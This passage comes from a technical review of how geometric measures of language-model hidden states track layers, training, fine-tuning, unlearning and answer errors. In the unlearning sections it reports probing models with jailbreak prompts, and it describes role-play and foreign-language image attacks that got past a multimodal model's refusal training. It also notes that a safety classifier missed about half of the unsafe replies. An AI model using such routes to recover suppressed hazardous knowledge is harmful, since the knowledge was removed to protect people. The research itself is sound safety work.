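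This evidence is all correlational, and Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that remove layers or constrain their dimension. They also note that other research, mainly on vision, links good generalisation to low intrinsic dimension, so a high value does not always indicate quality.

### Which layers make the best embeddings

Layer profiles may also help in choosing which layer to use when one needs a vector for a whole text. In *Layer by Layer*, the best layer for embedding tasks was often near the middle and beat the last layer by 2% to 16% on average, but finding it normally takes labelled examples. The paper therefore tests whether geometric scores could replace those examples. Besides entropy and curvature, it uses invariance scores, which compare two copies of each text with different typing errors added. A layer is invariant if it gives the two copies similar states and gives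 other texts different ones. InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME measure this in different ways.

In Pythia-410M, all six scores tracked average task performance across layers, with distance correlations between 0.76 and 0.86 (0 means no relationship and 1 a very strong one). The correlation was 0.85 for curvature and 0.81 for the entropy of tokens within a prompt. But the model has only 24 layers and each score changes gradually with depth, so these high correlations are little help in identifying which of the six quantities, if any, makes a layer useful.

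Using the scores to choose a layer is a harder test. *Layer by Layer* tried it on Pythia-410M and on LLM2Vec-8B, a version of Llama 3 that its developers adapted for embeddings. For each task, it picked the layer with the lowest value of one score:

| Choice of layer | Pythia-410M | LLM2Vec-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 45.5 | 63.9 |
| Lowest entropy across texts | 48.1 | 50.4 |
| Lowest InfoNCE | 46.2 | 64.3 |
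| Lowest DiME | 48.5 | 60.0 |
| Best layer, found with labels | 52.0 | 66.3 |

For Pythia, choosing a layer by DiME instead of taking the last one gained 3.0 of the 6.5 points available, and choosing by entropy gained 2.6. For LLM2Vec, both rules did worse than taking the last layer, and entropy lost 13.5 points. InfoNCE improved on the last layer in both models, but by less than a point. The comparison leaves out curvature, despite its high correlation.

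Slides from a 2025 talk on *Layer by Layer* recommend choosing the layer with the lowest entropy, for a promised improvement of 5–10%. The Pythia result is consistent with that figure, but the LLM2Vec result contradicts the advice as a general rule. The slides also refer to entropy within a prompt, while the published comparison used entropy across texts. Anyone with even a small labelled sample would do better to test the layers directly.

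Image models give another reason not to equate low entropy with useful states. AIM, which predicts an image piece by piece, has both an entropy valley and its best classification accuracy in the middle layers. Its successor AIMv2, which also learns from text, has the valley, but its middle layers have no accuracy advantage. In the other image models, accuracy rises towards the last layers.

### Blocks of similar layers

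CKA can compare every layer of a model with every other layer. For a 32-layer model, this gives a 32 × 32 table with 1s on the diagonal. If layers 5 to 12 resemble one another more than they resemble the rest, they appear as a bright square along the diagonal, and researchers interpret such squares as stages of processing.

Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, computed these tables for LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The middle layers formed blocks of high similarity, while the first two layers and the last one were less similar to the rest. Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, divide the layers of the models they studied into three phases, which they call feature extraction, compression and specialisation. CKA can show where such phases begin and end, but identifying what each phase does requires other evidence.

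A block of similar layers can arise even if the layers share no function, because each layer adds to a running vector. Suppose that hidden states start with a variance of 1 in every direction and that each layer adds unrelated variation with a variance of 0.1 in every direction. Given enough texts, CKA between two layers is the smaller variance divided by the larger. The starting state and the state ten layers later therefore score 1/2, and similarity fades gradually with distance. Now suppose that one layer raises the variance from 1 to 11. The states before and after it score only 1/11, or 0.09. The next ten layers raise the variance from 11 to 12, so the states at either end of that stretch score 0.92. The single large update produces a block with a sharp edge, even though each later layer still adds a variance of 0.1.

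High CKA within a block shows that the layers' updates are small relative to the vector they are added to, but the updates may still do quite different things. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear at layer 2 and shrink after layer 30, close to where Ding and colleagues found the edges of the block of similar layers. If their matrices included tokens with massive activations, these tokens alone could account for much of the block's high CKA. Repeating the comparison without them would show whether they do.

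### Merging, removing and transplanting layers

If layers in a block are redundant, a model should work without some of them. Ding and colleagues tested this by merging layers, starting near the top of the model and moving down. Their method takes one layer's weights and adds the differences between those weights and its neighbours' weights, so that one layer replaces several. It keeps adding neighbours while the merged model's final hidden states stay close to the original's. The researchers used CKA to motivate the approach and choose which layers to protect, but they used cosine similarity to decide each merge. The method also includes a short round of further training to recover lost performance.

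They measured accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would average about 36%:

| Model | Original | 20% of layers gone | 35% of layers gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 66.8 | 61.9 | 51.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 65.9 | 62.6 | 56.3 |

LLaMA2-7B kept about 84% of its advantage over guessing at 20% (7 of 32 layers) and about half at 35% (12 layers). Two methods that delete layers outright did worse at 20%, scoring 58.4 and 56.7, but one of them did slightly better at 35%.

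These results suggest that the layers are only partly redundant, since the model still works after losing several of them but performs worse. They don't show that CKA identified the right layers to merge, because the experiment didn't include equally large merges outside the blocks for comparison. Cheng and colleagues cite two other studies in which deleting late layers, apart from the last, did less harm than deleting earlier ones. This is consistent with earlier layers doing essential work, but damaging an early layer also disrupts every layer after it.

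Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a CKA-based boundary more directly in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. They studied six pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained to reason. Within each model, they computed CKA between states recorded at 11 places in every layer, then arranged the states along an axis so that those with similar patterns of CKA lay close together. For each pair, they picked the run of neighbouring layers that had moved most along the axis after reasoning training. This run covered 15–35% of the network.

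They copied the weights of these layers from the reasoning model into a third model, which had the same design and had been trained to follow instructions, and did no further training. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on the 87 mathematics problems used to choose the layers, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two harder sets. Copying the same number of entirely different layers lowered accuracy on average. In all 18 comparisons, the chosen layers also outperformed equally long blocks of consecutive layers chosen by how much the weights had changed or by the raw change in CKA.

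Because the researchers intervened on the weights and controlled for the number of layers, this is much stronger evidence than a block of high similarity in a CKA table. The choice of layers also depends on the analysis and the texts: layers they chose using Wikipedia passages generally produced smaller gains. On 413 further problems from the original benchmark, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.6 points in five of the six models and fell by 1.0 point in the other.

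Copying the layers did not transfer all of the reasoning models' strengths. In five of the six sets, the reasoning model scored 7.6 to 21.8 points higher on recalling facts, but the model with the copied layers stayed closer to its original level. The experiment therefore locates weights that help with mathematics but gives no evidence that facts are stored in the same place.

### Subject knowledge under prompting and fine-tuning

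In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at factual material, using 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. They recorded the last-token state at each layer and compared models given the question alone, models given up to five worked examples first, and models fine-tuned on similar questions. The smaller models reached similar accuracy with five examples and with fine-tuning.

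To see how the questions were grouped, they used a clustering method that finds unusually dense regions of points and doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance. They then scored how well the clusters matched the subjects, from about 0 for a chance match to 1 for a perfect one.

| Model | Best match with subjects, five examples | Match with answers in later layers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
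| Llama3-8B | 0.82 | about 0.25 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.72 | about 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | about 0.20 |

Without examples, the match between clusters and subjects stayed below 0.27. With five examples, the match was highest very early, around layer 3 or 4 of 32 in Llama3-8B, where more than 80% of the questions in 75 of the 77 clusters came from one subject. Clusters for related subjects were often neighbours, such as those for statistics, machine learning and computer science, or those for chemistry and physics.

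Worked examples may help a model recognise the subject early, but shared wording is a simpler explanation for this result. MMLU supplies only five worked examples per subject, so all the five-example prompts on astronomy, for instance, contain the same ones. Most of the text in those prompts is therefore identical, and an early layer could group them by shared words without recognising astronomy. Using examples from a different subject, or different examples for each question, would separate the two explanations. Related subjects also share vocabulary, so finding them close together is consistent with both.

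Fine-tuning mainly affected the second half of the network, where a few large clusters formed around the answer letters A to D. In the two smaller models, prompting with examples produced almost no such grouping, with scores below 0.05, even though accuracy was similar. A model can therefore answer equally well without arranging its late hidden states into one cluster per answer. The difference was smaller in Llama3-70B, where prompting with examples reached scores of 0.35 to 0.40.

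Doimo and colleagues found a peak in ID around layer 16 of Llama3-8B, between the layers that show these two kinds of clustering. ID peaked at about 14 for questions alone, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. Llama2-7B had no peak, but its clusters changed in the same two phases, so the transition can occur without an ID peak.

### Do the profiles reveal stages?

Several of these measurements exist for Llama 3 8B, so one can compare where each of them places a change:

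| Measurement | Where it changes or peaks |
|---|---|
| CKA between layers | the first two layers and the last stand apart |
| Subject clusters with five examples | layers 3–4 |
| ID on ordinary passages | a peak from about layer 7 to layer 20 |
| ID on MMLU questions | highest near layer 16 |
| Answer clusters after fine-tuning | mostly layers 20–30 |

The order is plausible: information about the input comes first, then a region of high dimension, then structure related to the output. But different measurements put the boundaries at different layers, so a single set of stages with sharp borders would be an oversimplification. For example, someone looking for the start of "semantic processing" could choose layer 3 if they mean recognising a subject, or layer 7 if they mean detecting an incoherent sentence.

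Agreement between profiles is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all describe the same running vector. In the first layers, a last-token state mostly reflects the final word. As attention blocks add information from earlier words, the states of different passages can vary in more ways, resemble the input less and become more useful to a classifier. This gradual process could by itself produce the rise in ID, the information imbalance and the improvement in probes. It would have to depend on meaningful text, since shuffled passages do not produce the peak, but it would not require a separate stage of abstraction. Massive activations can also create both the entropy valley and the edges of a CKA block. In addition, ID estimates may not measure dimension at all.

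The layer where a probe works best is a poor guide to the layer where a model uses the information. Later layers add to the running vector but don't necessarily erase what it contains, so a sentence's sentiment may become readable at layer 12 and stay readable through the final layer. The component that uses it could be in layer 13 or layer 28, or no component may use it at all. Fu and colleagues cite Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed properties from the hidden states and found that the model's predictions did not always depend on them.

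Last-token states can also miss processing that happens at earlier tokens. In the experiments by Meng and colleagues, the most effective state to restore was at the last token of the subject's name. In the Space Needle sentence, that token is "le", five positions before the end. A profile of last-token states would reflect "Seattle" only after attention had carried the relevant information to "of", the final token. The profile could show when the answer reaches the position that makes the prediction, but the model may have retrieved the fact several layers earlier.

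## Tracking training, fine-tuning and unlearning

A layer profile compares the layers of one finished model. The same measurements can also compare different versions of a model, to track how its representations change as developers train it on text, fine-tune it for a task, or remove unwanted knowledge.

### Comparing saved versions of a model

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. To track the geometry, a researcher runs the same texts through every checkpoint and records the representations at the same layer and token positions, keeping the number of points and the neighbourhood scale fixed. It helps to use one set of texts from the training data, a similar set held out of it, and a set on unrelated subjects. A change that appears in all three sets is general, while one absent from the unrelated texts is specific to what the model was learning.

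Intrinsic dimension, curvature and entropy describe each checkpoint separately, whereas CKA compares a checkpoint's representations with those of the starting model. If training changed which texts have similar representations but left the variance spread over as many directions as before, CKA would fall while the effective rank stayed the same.

The researcher also needs a second training run that differs only in its random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. Suppose one training method produces a model with a CKA of 0.80 to the original, and another produces one with 0.85. If repeated runs of the first method range from 0.75 to 0.88, the difference between the methods means little.

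Checkpoints from one training run share a coordinate system, unlike separately trained models, because each checkpoint is trained from the weights of the one before. Researchers can therefore directly compare directions in the checkpoints' hidden states.

### Three phases of pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They ran 15,000 web passages through each checkpoint and took last-token states from the last layer. They computed effective rank, which they call RankMe, and α, which describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink when the i-th is roughly proportional to i^(−α). The tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first when α is 1 and a hundredth when α is 2,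 so a higher α means fewer directions hold most of the variance.

The models' prediction loss fell almost steadily, but their geometry went through three phases:

| Phase | Effective rank | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | falls rapidly | outputs are repetitive and ignore the context |
| "Entropy-seeking" | rises two- to threefold | probabilities come to match the frequencies of short phrases |
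| "Compression-seeking" | falls | accuracy on trivia questions rises sharply |

"Entropy" in the second name refers to matrix-based entropy across texts, not output entropy. The phases appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and at intermediate layers too, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of one training run. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

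To measure memorisation of short phrases, Li and colleagues compared each Pythia model's probabilities with those of a simple counting model. The counting model finds the longest stretch of the preceding text that also occurs in the training data, then looks up which tokens followed it there. On the trivia questions, that stretch was five tokens or shorter 89% of the time. The rank correlation between the two models' probabilities peaked late in the expansion phase, then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved through both later phases, but most of the improvement on TriviaQA came during compression.

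The researchers conclude that models learn short phrases during expansion and learn to use long contexts during compression. The phrase measure directly supports the first claim. The second is less certain because trivia questions are short and answering them depends heavily on knowing the fact, so the late improvement could come from learning rarer facts.

Their own mathematical model gives some support to this alternative. It is a linear network in which each input is independent of the others, so it has no long contexts to learn from. It still goes through all three phases if some tokens are much more frequent than others and the hidden states have fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has tokens. Frequent tokens separate first. Rare tokens separate later and reuse the directions that already hold most of the variance, which lowers the effective rank. The compression phase disappeared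 when the researchers made all tokens equally frequent or gave the model enough coordinates.

Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational, but they also intervened on the finished models by deleting directions from the hidden states. In Pythia-1B, removing the ten directions with the most variance barely changed accuracy on SciQ, which was 83.8% before and 84.9% after. Keeping only those ten lowered it to 22.5%, close to chance. Li and colleagues take this as a reason to use measures that cover all the eigenvalues. The result is also a reason for caution about those measures, because effective rank and CKA both depend heavily on the ten directions whose removal barely changed accuracy.

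The study also covers post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In Tülu 3.1, which is based on Llama-3.1-8B, effective rank rose while the model learned from example answers and then from pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during the final stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could verify. After 2,400 steps of that stage, the model did better than its predecessor on competition mathematics with 16 attempts per problem, but worse with 256. This fits the researchers' view that a lower rank goes with less varied answers. But the three stages came in a fixed order and used different data, so the changes in rank may not be due to the training methods.

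### Local intrinsic dimension as a training signal

Developers usually decide when to stop fine-tuning by testing the model on held-out labelled examples. In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) propose tracking the mean local intrinsic dimension of the model's token vectors, which requires no labels. They report that this measure can show when further training will bring no improvement, when a model has begun to overfit (fit its training examples at the expense of new ones), and when it will grok. In grokking, accuracy on new examples rises suddenly, long after accuracy on the training examples is nearly perfect.

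For the two tasks that used real dialogues, Ruppik and colleagues pooled 60,000 token vectors from 7,000 inputs at the last layer. They applied TwoNN separately to the 128 nearest neighbours of each token and averaged the results. Because the pool contains many tokens from each text, these dimension estimates are not comparable with estimates that use only the last token of each text.

| Task | Mean local ID | Performance |
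|---|---|---|
| Tracking what a user wants in a dialogue (6 seeds) | fell, then levelled off after about 25,000 batches | accuracy on new dialogues levelled off at about the same time |
| Recognising emotions in dialogue (4 seeds) | fell from 9.94 to 7.25 in the first pass through the data, then rose to about 8 | loss on new dialogues rose after the first pass |
| Adding numbers modulo 197 (5 seeds) | rose, then fell only in the runs that generalised | accuracy on new sums began to rise as local ID began to fall |

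The dialogue-tracking result is the best evidence for the method. The loss on held-out dialogues was lowest after 7,500 batches, which would have suggested stopping there, but accuracy kept improving long afterward. Local ID was still falling at 7,500 batches, even when measured only on the training data.

The emotion result is more ambiguous. A score that counts every emotion equally improved until about the third pass through the training data, while one that weights emotions by their frequency declined after the second. Local ID was lowest after one pass, and stopping there would have meant lower accuracy on the rarer emotions.

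In the arithmetic task, a small two-layer transformer was trained on between 10% and 50% of all possible sums. With 10% or 15%, it learned the training sums but didn't generalise within 60,000 steps, and local ID stayed flat after its initial rise. With larger shares, it generalised and local ID dropped. Local ID therefore distinguished runs that training accuracy could not. But the drop coincided with the rise in accuracy on new sums, in individual runs as well as on average. Local ID did not give reliable advance warning of performance changes in any of the three tasks.

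The signal is also hard to interpret without knowing how training is going. Local ID was flat both when the dialogue model had finished learning and when the arithmetic model had failed to generalise. The rise of about 0.75 in the emotion task is also small. In a separate check on a different model, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate changed the ID estimates by more than 1.

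Local ID usually changed only on the kind of text used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning RoBERTa, an older model, on a collection of dialogues markedly lowered local ID on held-out dialogues from the same collection but hardly changed it on Reddit comments or Wikipedia. This pattern could help identify what a model was trained on. However, fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia not only lowered local ID on Wikipedia but also raised it on the other collections.

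Janapati and Ji fine-tuned two Llama models on 1,000 examples per task for 15 passes and measured the ID of last-token states. ID sometimes fell early in fine-tuning but generally rose later. The later rise may not contradict the idea that falling ID means progress, because the models tended to overfit after about four passes. It may be the pattern that Ruppik and colleagues saw in the emotion task. Janapati and Ji did not find ID to be a generally reliable guide to accuracy on new examples. To test ID as a stopping rule, a researcher would have to fix the rule in advance and compare the chosen checkpoints with those chosen by held-out loss.

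### Fine-tuning compared with examples in the prompt

A model can also learn a task through in-context learning, which uses solved examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Janapati and Ji compared this with fine-tuning on eight datasets and four models. With five or more examples in the prompt, ID was higher than in the fine-tuned models, whose ID stayed close to that of the original model without examples. Higher ID did not mean better performance, because the fine-tuned models were more accurate. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, they averaged 67.6%, compared with 43.1% for models given ten examples.

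Intrinsic dimension (ID) was more useful within in-context learning. In five of six combinations of model and dataset, the number of examples that gave the highest ID also gave the best or nearly the best accuracy.

Doimo and colleagues found the opposite ordering on MMLU. The choice of examples may explain part of the disagreement. Janapati and Ji drew them at random for each prompt, so two last-token states could differ because of the examples as well as the question. Doimo and colleagues used the same examples for every question in a subject, which removes much of that variation. Repeating the comparison with one fixed set of examples for every prompt would test this explanation. The studies also fine-tuned their models differently.

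### Reinforcement learning and forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often damages abilities it already had. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this forgetting under reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones, and under supervised training, where it imitates given answers. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

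The paper uses CKA to compare how far the two kinds of training move the hidden states, but its main predictor of forgetting comes from the outputs. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original's:

KL = Σ p_original × log (p_original / p_tuned)

If the original model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 nats. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence on the new task only, so they didn't need to know which old abilities were at risk. A curve predicting forgetting from the divergence explained 71% of the variance in the language models, and 96% in a small image classifier used for more controlled tests.

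In the classifier, it was also possible to calculate which correct labels would change the model's outputs least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from keeping the model's outputs close to what they were, which tends to happen because the model trains on its own answers.

CKA would be useful as a warning of forgetting only if it predicted forgetting better than KL divergence, which doesn't require access to hidden states. Comparisons of CKA drift should also match the models on new-task accuracy, because a model's representations may have changed less simply because it learned less of the task.

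### Suppressed or destroyed knowledge

Unlearning means training a model to lose specific knowledge, such as private data or instructions for making weapons. If the model then fails questions about that knowledge, it may have lost it, or it may still hold it but no longer produce it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by examining the model's internal representations, and checked their results by retraining.

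Their most detailed results come from Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a set of scientific abstracts and computer code for it to forget. One of their methods, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making these texts less probable. They used CKA to compare the original model with the unlearned and retrained ones at each layer, and added two other main measures:

- Principal-component shift measures how far the average hidden state has moved along the original model's top two principal components. The researchers average this distance over layers.
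- Fisher information is the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to each weight. When it is near zero, a small change to that weight hardly affects the output.

CKA subtracts the mean of each cloud of hidden states, so it cannot detect a movement that all the states share. The shift complements CKA by measuring only the movement of the mean.

In the retraining test, Xu, Yue and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the model on no more data than the unlearning had targeted. They call the forgetting reversible if this nearly restores the original accuracy. The table shows results for gradient ascent after 100 successive removal requests, with retraining on the forgotten texts. The original accuracy was 78.9%.

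| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Shift after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | Shift after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 133 | 2.1% | 105 |

At the two lower learning rates, CKA with the original model was high after retraining and Fisher information largely recovered. At the highest rate, CKA stayed low and the Fisher values remained shifted towards zero. Accuracy after unlearning poorly predicted which models would recover. In another run, at a learning rate of 0.000006, accuracy fell to 0.00% and the shift was 31.7, but retraining restored accuracy to about its original level.

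This supports using geometry alongside accuracy, but the learning rate alone would have sorted these runs just as well. There is also no shift beyond which recovery always fails. Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost completely failed to recover after a shift of 33.9, while Yi-6B recovered from 31.7. Within the Llama model, recovery can even be better after a larger shift. Accuracy returned to 77.2% after gradient ascent with a shift of 2.6, but reached only 43.6% after another unlearning method with a shift of 1.3.

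The retraining test has weaknesses of its own. Retraining on the forgotten texts could teach the knowledge again instead of uncovering it, so the researchers also retrained the model from the 0.000006 run on other data:

| Amount of retraining data, relative to the forgotten texts | Forgotten texts | Texts the model should keep | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
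| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on unrelated texts cannot teach a model the contents of particular abstracts, so the recovery to 65.7% suggests that some knowledge of the forgotten texts survived unlearning. But much of the accuracy on abstracts and code may come from general skill in English and programming, which gradient ascent also damaged and training on unrelated texts could restore. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the score of a model that had never trained on the forgotten texts.

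Failure to recover is also ambiguous. In one test of a gentler method, accuracy on the forgotten texts fell from 77.0% after unlearning to 61.6% after retraining on those same texts, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 37.8% to 7.3%, so the retraining itself must have done damage. "Irreversible" therefore means that this procedure did not restore the knowledge, though a better one might.

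Attempts to recover the knowledge without retraining are even less effective. On the model whose accuracy fell to zero, accuracy stayed at or below 0.03% with rephrased questions, a standard jailbreak prompt or five examples from the forgotten texts. A developer who tried only prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model could not easily regain its performance.

Xu, Yue and colleagues came closest to targeted deletion with a method that changes only the most influential weights. It lowered accuracy on the forgotten texts from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised that accuracy only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the texts to be kept also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. The test did not include retraining on the forgotten texts.

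### Large changes in behaviour with high CKA

A model's behaviour can change greatly while CKA stays high. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text, to refuse harmful written requests. They then tested it with images that contained such requests as text. Its rate of harmful responses to the images fell from 86% to 1%, but CKA between the original and unlearned models was 0.95 on harmful visual inputs. They used debiased CKA, so the high score is not an artefact of having only 100 inputs.

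Balaji and colleagues suggest that the unlearning shifted a decision boundary at the output without restructuring the hidden states. However, the training changed only adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's existing weights, and the adapters that produced the transfer were on the language model's attention blocks. If the final readout stayed the same, the hidden states must have moved relative to it, and CKA barely detected the movement.

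Suppose, for example, that a model refuses a request when one coordinate of its hidden state is positive. Three harmful images have values of −3, −2 and −1, so the model complies with all of them. If unlearning adds 4 to that coordinate, the values become 1, 2 and 3, and the model refuses all three. CKA between the old and new values is still exactly 1, because it subtracts the mean from each set, which leaves −1, 0 and 1 in both cases. The researchers computed CKA separately for each type of input, so it would miss any movement that all the harmful images shared. Principal-component shift could detect such a movement only if it lay partly along the top two components.

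Unlearning could also shift each image's representation by a different amount along a low-variance direction. This would barely affect CKA, even if the readout depended on that direction. Refusal is especially easy to change in this way because it can depend on the first few words of a response. A model that has begun with "I cannot" tends to go on to refuse.

The study tested unlearning from either text or images in three models, giving six cases. In five of them, lower CKA went with a stronger transfer of refusal from one kind of input to the other. The exception was one LLaVA case. CKA can therefore reflect changes in behaviour, but a high score does not rule out such changes.

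The high score does fit the idea that the knowledge was suppressed rather than destroyed. The unlearned LLaVA failed to give a recognisable refusal to 69% of 90 new images that presented harmful requests in 11 ways, such as role-play and other languages. Some of those responses were nonsense, and an automatic safety classifier judged only 16% unsafe. But people who checked a sample of responses from across the study found that the classifier had missed about half of the unsafe ones.

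## Predicting errors and uncertainty on single prompts

A measurement that works on single prompts could warn users that an answer is probably wrong, or flag a harmful request before the model responds. Several groups have built such detectors from intrinsic dimension and layer entropy, and many report high scores. Those scores are hard to judge unless we know how well simpler signals do on the same prompts.

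### What a detector has to beat

The usual score for a detector is the AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A geometric detector should have a higher AUROC than the model's output probability, the length of the text, and a linear probe on the same hidden states. It should also keep that advantage on data and models not used to fit it.

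Output probabilities are a natural alternative to representation measures because the model computes them anyway. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) scores an answer by combining the mean and maximum output entropy across its tokens. On eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, this score did better than every other tested method that needs only one pass and no hidden states.

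Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, so any quantity that grows with length will detect some errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested several error detectors, including one that uses effective rank, on three collections of questions. Effective rank correlated with answer length at 0.76 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.80 in Mistral-7B. With five solved examples in the prompt, its average AUROC was 0.678 and 0.697 in the two models, compared with 0.671 and 0.693 for counting the tokens in the answer.

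Labeling methods can make this problem worse. Many researchers count an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, exceeds a threshold. A long answer can fail this test even if it is correct, which inflates the scores of detectors that respond to length. On one collection, effective rank had an AUROC of 0.925 for Mistral with ROUGE labels but 0.678 when another language model judged the answers. People who checked 200 answers, many of them cases where the two methods disagreed, agreed with the model judge far more often than with ROUGE.

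One remedy is to compare only texts of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorts outputs into four equal groups by length and reports an AUROC for each. Its detector scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four groups, so length cannot explain most of its success. It scored 0.865 on the longest tenth of outputs, but there were only 31 of these.

Comparing intrinsic dimension and entropy with a probe matters because both measures summarize the hidden states. If a probe on those states does much better, the summary has lost useful information. But probes need labelled examples, so a detector that needs none could still be worth using if it performed nearly as well.

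### Local intrinsic dimension and truthfulness

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proposed a detector that needs no labels. To score one answer, they:

1. ran the model on 2,000 questions from the same dataset and recorded the last-token state of every answer at one layer
2. found the distances from the answer's state to its 500 nearest neighbours
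3. applied the maximum-likelihood formula for local ID to those distances, with a correction for uneven density

They treated a high local ID as a sign of a wrong answer. They reasoned that a true answer resembles human text, while a false one mixes the human text of the prompt with text the model made up and so needs more dimensions to describe. They used the layer just after the one where total local ID was highest. On TriviaQA, the average estimate was 8.7 for right answers and 12.0 for wrong ones.

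The table shows average AUROC over four question-answering datasets, with no solved examples in the prompts. Semantic entropy, the strongest baseline, samples ten answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how evenly the probability is spread over the groups.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Local ID | 0.746 | 0.764 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.694 | 0.736 |
| Predictive entropy over ten sampled answers | 0.663 | 0.716 |
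| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.614 | 0.618 |
| The model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.540 | 0.576 |

Local ID therefore beat both output uncertainty and a trained classifier. It also kept its accuracy when the neighbours came from a different dataset, with scores from 0.724 to 0.765. But its advantage over semantic entropy nearly disappeared when the prompt included five solved examples. Local ID scored 0.001 to 0.010 higher in three of these four comparisons and 0.012 lower in the fourth.

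Yin and colleagues did not compare local ID with answer length, and their main results use ROUGE labels. They report similar results with other labelling methods, but these do not replace a length baseline.

The final word affects other ID estimates and could also affect local ID. If models make more mistakes about obscure people, the detector could catch some of those mistakes just by responding to rare surnames.

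It is also doubtful that the score measures local dimension. The AUROC rose with the number of neighbours and was highest when nearly all the reference answers counted as neighbours. The formula gives a high value whenever a point's distances to its neighbours are nearly equal, as they are for any point far from the whole cloud. Suppose a cloud has a radius of 1 and a point lies 10 away from its centre. The point's distances to the cloud are then all between 9 and 11, and the formula gives about 5 or more even if the cloud is a straight line, which has dimension 1. The detector may therefore respond to how unusual an answer's hidden state is.

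*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* later tested the method on five datasets and found almost no signal. Average AUROC was 0.530 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.558 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.531 and 0.656 for semantic entropy. On the three datasets that both studies used, local ID scored between 0.497 and 0.552, whereas Yin and colleagues had reported 0.708 to 0.775.

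The newer study used different models and different labels, which came from exact matching and a model judge, so it does not show why the result failed to carry over. Part of the problem with Llama was that it often kept writing after answering, so the last token could belong to irrelevant text. Truncating each answer after its first sentence improved every detector in the study. But Mistral usually stopped after answering, and local ID was still close to chance for Mistral.

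Intrinsic dimension (ID) was more useful for choosing where to put a probe. The same study computed the ID of the whole dataset at every layer and chose the first substantial peak, ignoring small early peaks followed by a steady rise. On questions, a small neural network trained on that layer's last-token states had an average AUROC of 0.725 for Llama and 0.853 for Mistral. This was barely better than choosing the layer where the network had the lowest validation loss, which gave 0.725 and 0.846. The gain was larger on summaries, at 0.608 against 0.591 for Llama and 0.771 against 0.712 for Mistral. Because the ID was used only to choose the layer and the trained network detected the errors, these results are not evidence that the ID of a single answer reveals an error.

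### Prompt dimension, surprisal and malicious prompts

The ID of the token cloud within a prompt is related to how well the model predicts that prompt. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, compared it with average surprisal, which is

−(1/N) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)

for a prompt of N tokens. Prompts with higher ID had higher average surprisal in all four models tested. The correlation was already present in the early layers and did not depend on the estimator.

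They explain the relationship starting from the last layer. The readout is a linear map, so the vocabulary scores it produces have nearly the same intrinsic dimension as the hidden states. If those scores vary in more independent ways, the probability can spread over more tokens, which raises output entropy. Over a long prompt, average entropy is close to average surprisal.

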